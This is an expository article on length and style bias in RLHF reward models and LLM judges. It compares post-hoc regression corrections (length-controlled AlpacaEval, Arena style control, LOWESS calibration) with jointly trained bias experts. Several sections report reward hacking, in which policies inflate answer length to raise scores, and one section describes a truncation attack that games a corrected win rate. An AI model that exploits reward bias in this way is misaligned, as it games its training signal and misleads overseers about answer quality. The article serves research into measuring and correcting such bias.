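# Correcting reward bias after training or during it: regression adjustment compared with a jointly trained bias model

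## Why reward scores favour long answers, and two places to correct them

A reward model is a language model modified to take in a prompt and an answer and return a single number, which should measure how good the answer is. Developers train chat assistants on these numbers because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, and people can grade only a limited number of answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

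The scores, however, also reflect properties other than quality. An answer that is longer, or has more lists and headings, often scores higher for that reason alone, so a language model trained on the scores learns to write longer and more heavily formatted answers. A spurious feature is a measurable property that changes the score without making the answer better, and length is the most familiar example. One can correct for such features after the reward model has produced its scores or by training the reward model differently.

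### From preference pairs to a score

The raw material is pairs. A person, or sometimes another model, compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Write x for a prompt together with one answer to it, and r(x) for the score. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links scores to choices by assuming that

P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

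Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The training loss for a pair of answers is 0.69 when their scores tie and 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and it keeps growing as the rejected answer's score rises above the chosen one's. According to Lambert, the score usually comes from a single linear layer on top of a language model, which takes as input the model's internal state at the answer's last token (a word or piece of a word).

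The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. The loss also has no term for why a person liked an answer, so using any feature that helps distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones will lower it, including length.

A judge does a similar job without this training. It is a general-purpose language model prompted to pick the better of two answers or to grade one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model as a map from a prompt and one answer to a real number, and a judge as a map from a prompt and two answers to a choice. Evaluators add up these choices into win rates. The difference matters for correction because a reward model gives each answer a number that one can adjust, while a judge that compares answers gives only a choice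 between them.

### From a score to a policy

The language model being trained is called the policy. The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, which involves no training. It samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The training itself does not use a reward model, but a reward model can still label the pairs. For *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) sampled five answers to each of about 60,000 instructions, scored them with a reward model, and used the scores to label the pairs for DPO.

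Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are reinforcement learning in the ordinary sense. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the answers that beat expectations more probable. PPO trains a further network to supply the expectation. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes for each one an advantage,

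A_i = (r_i − group mean of r) / (group standard deviation of r).

If the answers in a group are equally good and differ only in length, the length bonus causes all the spread in r. The division then scales that spread to the same size as in any other group, however small the bonus was.

Both methods usually maximise the expected score minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from its starting point. The policy that does best on this objective has a known form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, take as the basis of their analysis:

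π*(answer | prompt) ∝ π_start(answer | prompt) × exp(r(x)/β).

With β = 0.1, an undeserved bonus of 0.3 multiplies the relative odds of an answer by e³, or about 20. Real training runs stop short of this optimum, but they move towards it, which suggests why a bias that looks minor in the scores may have a large effect on the policy.

### How length gets into the score

People often choose longer answers. In the chat application behind Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of comparisons, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, found that length affected votes more than any other style feature they examined on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two anonymous models. Instructions to annotators also favour longer answers. Li,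 Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, point out that annotators are told to pick the more informative answer, and informative answers tend to be longer.

Some of this association with length is surely not bias. Both sets of votes are observational, and the Chatbot Arena analysis warns that length and substance may rise together, as when an answer to a reasoning question includes its working. Removing the whole association would then over-correct, penalising good answers for being thorough.

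Reward models can learn a strong preference for long answers from data that favour them only fairly mildly. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the preferred answer was the longer one in 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT (long-form questions with human labels), 59.6% in Stack (technical questions with labels from upvotes) and 63.1% in RLCD (dialogues with machine-made preferences). When they trained reward models on these datasets and scored eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively.

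They argue that reward models favour long answers because length is easy to learn. They tracked the gap between the two answers' scores on each training pair over several passes through the data. On most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little about them. The pairs it got right by a large gap were mostly ones where the longer answer was preferred, and the pairs it got wrong by a large gap were mostly ones where the shorter answer was preferred. Balancing the data by length only partly helped. On WebGPT it removed the correlation between length and reward but left accuracy at 52.6%, barely above chance, and on RLCD the correlation only fell to 0.62.

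Controlled rewrites point to the same exaggeration. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model make answers wordier while changing as little else as possible, and found that reward models and judges chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the average correlation with a reward model's choices was +0.36, compared with −0.12 for human choices on the rewritten pairs. These estimates are rough, with 100 queries per feature, but faithful copying of human preferences can't easily explain the difference in sign.

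The policy also contributes, because it can lengthen an answer just by generating more tokens but may lack the knowledge to make it more accurate. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the resulting growth in length as the most common form of reward hacking, which means raising the score at the expense of what it should measure. The problem persists with recent models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, with GRPO against a strong open reward model from the Skywork series. Average answers on a benchmark of chat prompts grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. When they rescaled the reward by length, the score reached 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, so the improvement did not depend on longer answers.

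Reward models can also be biased against length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) padded correct answers to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480 and compared each version with a wrong answer. All five reward models they tested showed some length effect. An older one rewarded padding, but several newer ones penalised it enough to rank some concise wrong answers above verbose correct ones. The five included the Skywork model that Li, Lou and colleagues used, but a length effect measured on school mathematics may have a different sign from one that a policy exploits on chat prompts.

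### A reward made of length alone

The experiment that did most to bring the problem into focus is by now a piece of history. Singhal and colleagues took 7-billion-parameter Llama models that had already learned to follow instructions and trained them further with PPO, once with an ordinary reward model and once with a reward that ignored everything but length:

R(answer) = 1 − |length / L − 1|.

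This peaks at a target length L, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared each trained model with its starting model on 500 held-out prompts per dataset. A further baseline was the longest of eight answers sampled from the starting model.

| Dataset | Win rate, standard PPO | Win rate, length-only PPO | Win rate, longest of 8 | Share of PPO's reward gain not due to length |
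|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% | 2.0% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% | 27.2% |

The team calculated the last column separately. They sorted answers into 20-token bins, measured how much standard PPO raised the reward within each bin, and divided the weighted average of those gains by the total gain. On WebGPT, almost all of the improvement in reward came from answers moving into longer bins.

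The experiment shows that, by this measure, a learned reward model could add almost nothing to a formula based only on length. It does not show that RLHF only lengthened answers. The simulated annotators may favour length themselves, as the paper concedes. Length-only PPO also beat the longest-of-8 baseline on WebGPT and RLCD with shorter answers, so something besides length had changed. The penalty for drifting from the starting model probably helped, since without it the win rates on those two datasets fell to 53% and 51%.

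### Two places to correct it

A simple equation, adapted from Huang and colleagues, makes it possible to compare the remedies:

r(x) = q(x) + b(c(x)).

Here q is the quality we want the score to measure, c is a measurable feature such as the number of tokens, and b is the bias, the amount the feature adds to or subtracts from the score. Suppose a short answer has quality 1.0 and a length bias of 0.1, while a long one has quality 0.8 and a length bias of 0.4. Their scores are 1.1 and 1.2, so the worse answer scores higher.

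The equation does not determine q and b, because subtracting any function of length from b and adding it to q leaves r unchanged. The scores alone are therefore not enough to tell whether a reward model overvalues length or rightly rewards thoroughness. Separating q from b requires a further assumption, and much of the disagreement between methods is about which one to make.

Post-hoc adjustment corrects the scores without changing the reward model. It estimates the bias, b̂, from how scores vary with c across a batch of answers, then replaces r(x) with r(x) − b̂(c(x)). Huang and colleagues fit a curve of score against length and subtract it, which took 30 seconds for 300,000 scores on one processor. Their key assumption is that the average difference in true quality between two answers does not depend on their lengths. Chatbot Arena and Scale AI apply the same idea to comparisons between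 models by adding a length term to the regression that turns votes into rankings.

Joint training intervenes earlier, by having two models share the preference loss. Their combined output replaces r(x) in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the main expert is meant to learn q while the bias expert learns b. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) pair a main expert of 7 billion parameters with a bias-only expert of 560 million, and add noise to the small model's inputs so that it can learn little except crude properties like length. Where the bias expert already accounts for a choice, the loss is small, so training pushes the main expert less toward the same shortcut. Developers then discard the bias expert and train the policy on the main expert's score alone. *ODIN* (2024) similarly separates content quality from length inside the reward model. Joint training makes a less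 visible assumption, that the bias expert captures all of the bias and none of the quality.

The value of either remedy depends partly on whether the correction still works when a policy is optimised against it. Developers fit and test a correction on a fixed set of prompts and answers, the audit distribution. Optimisation then moves the policy towards different answers, the policy-induced distribution, where the fitted curve or the main expert may be wrong in ways that no earlier test could reveal. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published mitigation works and found that none reported the evidence needed to certify that the method had removed a bias rather than shifted the pressure onto another feature.

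The other question is whether someone who did not build the correction can check it. A customer or outside researcher might receive a table of scores and a fitted curve, or only the final weights of a main expert, after the bias model trained with it has been deleted. We need to know what they could test in each case, and whether a correction that passed would deserve more trust than an unchecked one.

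## Removing length and style effects from judge comparisons

Post-hoc adjustment is easiest to follow on a leaderboard, which ranks finished models using preferences from a judge or from voters that nobody can retrain. One such leaderboard, AlpacaEval, has a fixed set of 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into an early chat demo. The evaluated model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, then gives the probability that it prefers the evaluated model's answer. The average of these probabilities is the evaluated model's win rate.

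AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order of the two answers but did not correct for length, because human annotators showed a similar preference for longer answers. This choice became harder to defend once developers were competing on the leaderboard and could raise a model's win rate just by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a correction that needs only the judge's existing preferences and the lengths of the answers.

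### A win rate at equal length

A length-controlled comparison estimates what the win rate would be if the evaluated model's answers were as long as the baseline's. In causal inference, length is called a mediator here because the choice of model affects the length of the answers, which in turn affects the judge. Part of the model's effect on the win rate therefore passes through length. The controlled direct effect is the effect that remains when the mediator is held fixed, in this case at a length difference of zero.

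Nobody rewrites the answers to make their lengths equal. A logistic regression estimates the result instead. For evaluated model m, baseline b and instruction x, it predicts

P(judge prefers m) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ),

where σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model, d is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference.

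The first term is the general strength of one model relative to the other. In the last term, γ_x measures how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and the ψ values let this difficulty affect some models more than others. The regression includes difficulty because it explains variation that would otherwise make the other estimates noisier. Difficulty is not a mediator, since the choice of model does not cause it.

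The middle term represents the length effect. Dividing by s puts length differences on a common scale, and the tanh function makes their effect level off as they grow. The tanh value is 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96 for an answer two standard deviations longer, so the second standard deviation adds much less than the first.

The fitting goes in three steps.

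1. Fit one regression to the results of all models together, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at 1, and keep only the difficulty γ_x of each instruction.
2. For each model separately, fit θ, φ and ψ to its 805 comparisons, using the difficulties from the first step.
3. Set the length term to zero, compute the predicted probability for each instruction, and average.

The length-controlled win rate is therefore

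100 × average over x of σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ).

Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4 on some instruction, φ is 1, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.76, so the regression predicts a win with probability σ(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. Without the length term, the predicted probability is σ(−0.4), or 40%.

Fitting each model separately means that adding a new model to the leaderboard leaves the other models' published scores unchanged. However, newer models' results never improve the estimates of instruction difficulty. Dubois and colleagues considered this trade-off worthwhile.

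The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate. Swapping m and b changes the sign of every term in the regression, including the length term, because tanh is an odd function. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the win rate of m over b is 100% minus the win rate of b over m, and a model compared with itself gets 50%. Both properties still hold when one of the terms is removed. Cruder corrections can break them. If two models tie at 50% and one writes twice as much, dividing each win rate by relative length gives 25% and 100%, which don't sum to 100%.

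### What the correction changed

Dubois and colleagues call a metric gameable if telling a model to be more concise or more verbose changes the metric's result. They ran several models with the standard prompt, a prompt asking for as much detail as possible, and a prompt asking for the shortest answer that still contained the necessary information.

| Model | Concise prompt: raw → length-controlled | Standard prompt: raw → length-controlled | Verbose prompt: raw → length-controlled |
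|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |

The correction reduced the normalised standard deviation across the three prompts from 25% to 10% (the paper's table gives the first figure as 26%). The effect of the prompt almost disappeared for Mixtral, but not for Claude 2.1. On the raw metric, Claude 2.1 prompted to be verbose easily beat GPT-4 with its standard prompt, and it still matched GPT-4 after the correction, at 30.3 against 30.2.

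The ideal figure may not be zero, because a model told to be as concise as possible may leave out something useful, and a good metric should then give it a lower score. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's remaining drop from 50.0 to 41.9 could come from such omissions, and the experiment can't separate their effect from leftover length bias.

The correction also changed the leaderboard rankings. The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Claude 3 Opus went from 29.0% to 40.4%. Open models that had gone through RLHF fell the furthest. One Mistral model, trained with DPO and then sampled best-of-16, wrote answers 28% longer than the baseline's and dropped eight places. Dubois and colleagues suggest that developers of open models may have exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers, which seems reasonable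 because AlpacaEval was a natural target for them.

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" checked its rankings against people's preferences by comparing them with Chatbot Arena's over 38 models. Correcting for length raised the Spearman correlation, which compares only orderings, from 0.94 to 0.98. That was the highest of any benchmark the researchers knew of in 2024, but the improvement was not conclusive (bootstrap p = 0.07).

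This result is odd because Arena's voters also like long answers, so one might expect a judge to agree with them less once its length preference is removed. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to take this worry seriously. It models a judge's score as a rescaled hidden human score plus contributions from measurable features, and estimates those contributions using human labels. The coefficient on length was negative for all six judges on both datasets (2,780 rated answers from BigGen Bench and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena), which means that, relative to people, the judges favoured shorter answers. GPT-4 Turbo, the AlpacaEval judge, showed the same pattern.

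Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Dubois and colleagues because they looked at individual answers, while the AlpacaEval check looked at rankings of whole models. Their estimates are associations in observational data, and they found no significant gaps between judges and people on technical questions, though with a smaller sample. The finding also seems hard to reconcile with the rewriting experiments of Bharadwaj and colleagues, in which evaluators tended to pick the padded version. Both could be right, because padding adds little besides words, whereas a naturally longer answer often has more content, which people may reward more than judges do.

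Removing length effects from a judge's scores is a different goal from matching human preferences. If people and judges both value a feature, removing its effect from the judge's scores alone can widen the gap between them, as Maia Polo and colleagues point out. The length-controlled win rate aims to remove length effects. Its high correlation with Chatbot Arena is encouraging evidence that it also matches human preferences, but only for the ranking of models that existed in early 2024.

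### Cutting answers short on purpose

A correction that gives credit to short answers creates a new way to manipulate the score. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting nearly all of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The raw win rate of these mostly useless answers was 3.7%, but without any safeguard, their length-controlled win rate was 25.9%.

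In a simplified case, suppose nine in ten answers are a few characters long and almost always lose, while the rest are full length and win half the time, so the true win rate is about 5%. Because short answers lose far more often than full-length ones, the regression fits a large φ and a model term near zero. Step three then removes the length term, which leaves a predicted win rate of about 50% at equal length.

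The remedy is to add a weak penalty on the length coefficient φ to the fitting objective. The penalty grows with the size of φ, so the regression fits more of the losses by lowering the model term, which stays in the score after the length term is removed. With the penalty, the manipulated set scored 12.2. Dubois and colleagues found that the penalty hardly changed ordinary models' scores.

That is still more than three times the raw figure. But every listed version of GPT-4 had a length-controlled win rate above 30 with its answers intact, so even the unpenalised attack would have been a poor way to climb the leaderboard. The attack matters more as a sign that the regression can attribute losses to short answers when the cause is poor quality.

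Two simpler corrections existed at the time. A length-balanced win rate averages separately over the comparisons where the model's answer is longer and those where it is shorter. It had a correlation of 0.95 with Chatbot Arena and a gameability of 15%, but truncating answers raised it by 40.8 points, because a few intact answers could form a whole group. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. It did surprisingly well, with a correlation of 0.96, the same gameability, and a gain from truncation of only 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression with its penalty. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression mainly because its output has a definite meaning as a win rate. Researchers have since inflated length-controlled win rates in other ways.

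### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to visitors' votes, with one strength β for each model. In August 2024 it began to offer a version that adjusts for style, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes (LMSYS was the research group behind the site). The change is small. In place of σ(β_A − β_B), the probability that answer A beats answer B becomes

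σ( β_A − β_B + w · z ),

where z is a list of style differences between the two answers and w a list of weights. The regression estimates the weights and the strengths together, and the adjusted ranking uses the strengths alone.

The four style features were length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages in Markdown, the markup that chatbots use for formatting. The difference in each feature is relative, (A − B) / (A + B), where A and B are the two answers' values, and is then normalised. Before normalisation, a gap of 20 tokens gives a difference of 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

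| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the normalisation gives each feature a standard deviation of one, a weight of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. In the second row, which leaves length out of the regression, lists appear to matter three or four times as much as they do when length is included. Heavily formatted answers are usually long, so the weight on formatting included part of the effect of length. The weight on any feature, even length, could also reflect the effects of correlated features missing from the regression.

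Adjusting for all four features moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th, while a version of ChatGPT-4o stayed first. The shifts were, if anything, larger on a subset of hard prompts, where GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. If the regression separates presentation from substance, small models had been doing well partly because of presentation. LMSYS hoped to test that assumption with randomised trials.

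*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone to the list of style features. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the tone of each model's side of a conversation into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive. Length still had by far the largest weight, at 0.238. The weights for tone were 0.029 for very positive, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative, and the number of emoji made almost no difference (−0.004). After this adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

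Tone illustrates what a single weight per feature misses. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this reflects prompts such as "Roast me", where the user has asked to be insulted and a polite answer fails. A weight averaged over all prompts can't distinguish requested insults from gratuitous ones. Length has the same problem, since some prompts call for an essay and others for a single word.

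By late 2026 this kind of adjustment was a standing part of the site, now called Arena. Arena's *FAQ*, as it stood in September 2026, explains that the site turns votes into ratings with a Bradley-Terry model and adds extra features to the model to control for style. The site's July 2025 review of its own data, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, already used style-controlled overall scores. It is less clear whether the ranking visitors see first is the adjusted one. In a Hugging Face discussion thread, *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti complained that a model in the website's top ten was missing from Arena's public table of style-controlled text scores. A maintainer updated the table, which suggests that the website's ranking and the style-controlled table should match.

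Arena has also used the method for biases unrelated to style. The *Leaderboard Changelog* records that on 12 May 2026 the site began to count votes from ordinary chats that it converts into a comparison partway through. In these votes, the model on the left had an advantage, and so did any model from the same company as the one that had written the earlier turns. Arena added a feature for each bias to the regression to absorb its effect. The second bias is a better candidate for this treatment than length, because coming from the same company as the earlier model is plainly not a merit of the new answer, while length could be.

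### Two recent evaluations

The choice of features can change model rankings considerably, as in Scale AI's SEAL Showdown from September 2025. Its regression includes differences in token count, number of Markdown elements and loading time, along with an indicator for the model the user was already talking to. Compared with the unadjusted ranking, adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, and left GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1 tied for first.

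Loading time is the more debatable feature. Users preferred answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI conjectures that they associated the wait with more careful thought. But models that reason at length before answering are slow because of that reasoning. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. If the extra reasoning improved some of its answers, part of that drop penalizes the model for the reasoning that improved them. Scale AI reports that the reasoning versions won more often on difficult prompts, and it acknowledges that features missing from the regression could explain the associations it found.

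Length adjustment can also make almost no difference. *NoeVera* (Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues, November 2026) evaluated AI research assistants on 48 held-out tasks about running language models efficiently. Two judges graded each answer against reference points for the task. A mixed-effects model, a regression that allows groups of results to have their own baselines, estimated what each score would have been at 1,240 words. The adjustment came to less than 0.01 on a scale where the systems mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.9, and no ranking changed. Perhaps a judge with specific points to look for relies less on length than one that picks the better of two answers. The evaluation did not test that explanation, but reporting the size of the adjustment lets readers see how much the conclusions depend on it.

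### When a model is always longer

All of these regressions estimate what would happen at equal length, or at some chosen length, from answers that mostly had other lengths. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, object that AlpacaEval never checks whether the data can support such an estimate. To estimate the effect of a treatment, one needs some subjects of every kind who received it and some who did not, a condition known in causal inference as positivity, or overlap. Here that means some long and some short answers from every model. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, there are no comparisons at equal length, and the regression can only extrapolate.

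D'Oosterlinck and colleagues take their example from their own experiments, in which they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in many different ways. One version, trained to imitate answers from the stronger model GPT-4 Turbo, raised its length-controlled win rate by 7.0 points. The version that did best on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, raised its win rate by 5.1 points. On MixEval-Hard, the best gains were 2.5 points for the imitating version and 7.7 for the other. The imitating version's answers had grown by an average of 1,883 characters, and they suspect that overlap had failed and that the correction had left some of the length bonus in place.

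They offer this only as a possibility. They did not examine how the lengths overlapped, and a model might well improve at open-ended chat without improving as much on questions with fixed answers. But the regression formula suggests that the suspicion is reasonable. If a model's answers are always between 1.5 and 3 standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the tanh term only varies between 0.91 and 0.995. The term is then practically constant, so the fit can barely distinguish a constant bonus for length from a constant advantage in quality. The result depends largely on the penalty on φ, which pushes the bonus into the model term. This penalty, meant as a safeguard against truncated answers, therefore probably makes the correction too weak for uniformly verbose models.

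Arena is less exposed to this problem because all its models share one weight for length. If one model never writes briefly, votes on other models' shorter answers still help estimate the weight. This requires the stronger assumption that extra length earns every model the same bonus. AlpacaEval avoids that assumption by fitting a separate φ for each model, but each model's own answers must then vary in length.

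D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting a model for longer or shorter answers when overlap is missing. The gameability test already uses concise and verbose prompts in a similar way, so the extra data would be easy to collect. A model told to be brief may answer differently from one that is brief by default, but prompting still seems better than extrapolating. At the least, a leaderboard could publish the range of length differences used to compute each corrected score.

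### Why the corrected win rate is not a reward

Dubois and colleagues encourage others to try their kind of correction in RLHF, but the length-controlled win rate could not serve as a training signal in its current form. Once the length term is removed, the formula depends only on the model and the instruction, not on the answer itself. Two answers from the same model to the same instruction therefore have the same corrected probability of winning, even if one is excellent and the other is wrong. Best-of-N would have no basis for choosing between them, and in GRPO every answer in a group would have the same reward and therefore zero advantage.

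The remaining terms would be hard to obtain during training. The difficulty γ_x exists only for AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, not for new training prompts. The strength θ_m belongs to one fixed model, but a policy changes with every update and would need new comparisons each time. These limits don't matter for a leaderboard, which needs only one number per model and can average over hundreds of answers to get it. Arena's strengths are averages in the same sense.

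One could instead keep the judge's preference for a particular answer and subtract only the fitted length term from its log-odds. That would give each answer its own corrected score relative to the baseline's answer to the same prompt. This estimator would differ from the one Dubois and colleagues tested, and its φ would come from the lengths a model produced before training changed them. The method of Maia Polo and colleagues also returns a corrected rating for each answer, but fitting it requires human labels. A reward model is a simpler starting point because it already gives every answer its own score.

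## Subtracting a fitted length curve from reward scores

The simplest correction charges every answer a fixed price per character:

corrected score = r(x) − α · |x|,

where |x| is the answer's length in characters and α is the price. A usual value of α is 0.001, so 1,000 extra characters, or roughly 170 words, cost an answer one point. This length penalty needs no training and no data beyond the scores.

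The same length penalty affects reward models differently because their scores are on different scales. Huang and colleagues plotted scores from ten reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. Scores from the InternLM2-7B reward model mostly fell between −4 and 4, while those from Eurus-RM-7B ran from about −1,000 to 1,000. The penalty left the correlation between Eurus-RM-7B's scores and length unchanged at 0.31. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM started with almost no length preference (a correlation of −0.04), and the same penalty gave it a clear preference for short answers (−0.30).

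The right length penalty α also depends on how much the two answers in a pair differ in length. About 60% of RewardBench pairs differ by fewer than 600 characters, compared with about 40% of AlpacaEval pairs, so a given α changes more results on AlpacaEval.

Huang and colleagues tried ten values of α, the penalty per character, on 33 reward models. The usual 0.001 did best, raising the RewardBench score by 2.18 points on average, while some other values made accuracy collapse. Putting every model's scores on a common scale before applying the penalty raised the gain to 2.75 points. Even then, someone has to choose α, and the penalty is the same for the 5,000th character as for the 100th.

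### Estimating the curve

Huang and colleagues' post-hoc calibration uses the reward scores themselves to estimate how much added length changes the score, and lets this effect vary with length. As before, it splits the score into quality and bias, r(x) = q(x) + b(c(x)), where the feature c is length. The procedure has four steps.

1. Score a batch of answers, and record the length and score of each.
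2. For each answer i, take the fraction f of the batch closest to it in length. Give each neighbour j the weight (1 − (d_ij / d_i)³)³, where d_ij is the difference in length between i and j, and d_i is the largest such difference among the neighbours. Fit a weighted straight line of score against length, and read off its value at the length of i.
3. Measure the distance e between each score and its fitted value, and let s be the median distance. Multiply the answer's weight by (1 − (e / 6s)²)², or by zero if e exceeds 6s, and fit the lines again. Repeat this a few times, so that a handful of freak scores can't bend the curve.
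4. Subtract the fitted value, r̂(c), from each score.

Steps 2 and 3 are a standard smoothing method called LOWESS (locally estimated scatterplot smoothing), available in ordinary statistics software. The fraction f was one third for large batches and 0.9 for RewardBench, which supplies only 5,970 answers. The estimated difference in quality between two answers is then

[r(x₁) − r(x₂)] − [r̂(c₁) − r̂(c₂)].

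In the earlier example, a short answer scores 1.1 and a worse, longer one scores 1.2. If answers of those two lengths score 0.9 and 1.2 on average, the corrected scores are 0.2 and 0.0, so the short answer now scores higher. The curve's height includes average quality as well as bias, but only the difference between its values at the two lengths affects the comparison.

A cruder version replaces the local lines with a plain average of all scores within a fixed distance in length. It gained less on RewardBench (2.29 points, compared with 2.93 for the local lines) and occasionally failed badly. When Huang and colleagues used a Qwen chat model trained with DPO as an implicit reward model, the plain average cut its score from 71.5 to 49.9.

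### Three assumptions

The calibration recovers the true margin between two answers only under three assumptions.

- **Zero expected margin.** Whatever the lengths of two answers, neither is better on average: E[q(x₁) − q(x₂) | c(x₁) = c₁, c(x₂) = c₂] = 0 for all c₁ and c₂.
- **Sufficient density.** The batch contains enough answers near every length to estimate an average there.
- **Slow variation.** The bias changes gradually with length: |b(c₁) − b(c₂)| ≤ K · |c₁ − c₂| for nearby lengths and some constant K.

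The most important assumption is the zero-margin assumption, that average quality is the same at every length. The average score at length c is the average quality at that length plus the bias b(c). If the assumption holds, subtracting the average score at c₂ from the average score at c₁ cancels the quality and leaves exactly b(c₁) − b(c₂). If longer answers really are better on average, the fitted curve includes some of that quality, and subtracting the curve removes it from the scores.

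The density condition seems easy to satisfy. When Huang and colleagues ran the calibration on random subsets of RewardBench, 5% of the pairs improved accuracy about as much as 50% did, and even 1%, around 30 pairs, gave more than half of that gain.

The assumption is about two answers to the same prompt, but the procedure fits one curve to answers from all prompts. Under Bradley-Terry training, a reward model can add any constant to each prompt's scores. If prompts that draw long answers happen to have high constants, the pooled curve will rise more steeply with length than the bias within any single prompt, and subtracting it will overcorrect.

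Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the zero-margin assumption can fail on particular sets of prompts, such as ones that all ask for a concise answer. To handle these cases, they multiply the fitted difference by a constant γ, where 0 leaves the scores unchanged and 1 applies the full correction. The assumption fails on RewardBench, where the shorter answer is correct 60% of the time. The best γ there was 1.4, which goes beyond neutrality and gives short answers an advantage. Adjusting γ can therefore account for a known relation between length and quality, but someone again has to choose the value, and choosing it well requires knowledge that the scores don't contain.

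### Benchmarks and rankings

On RewardBench, LOWESS calibration raised the average score of the 33 reward models by 2.93 points. It lowered the scores of five models, by about one point at most. The average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.293 to 0.023, while the fixed penalty reduced it to 0.209. Calibration reversed few choices by models that were fairly neutral about length, and more by models with a stronger preference for either long or short responses.

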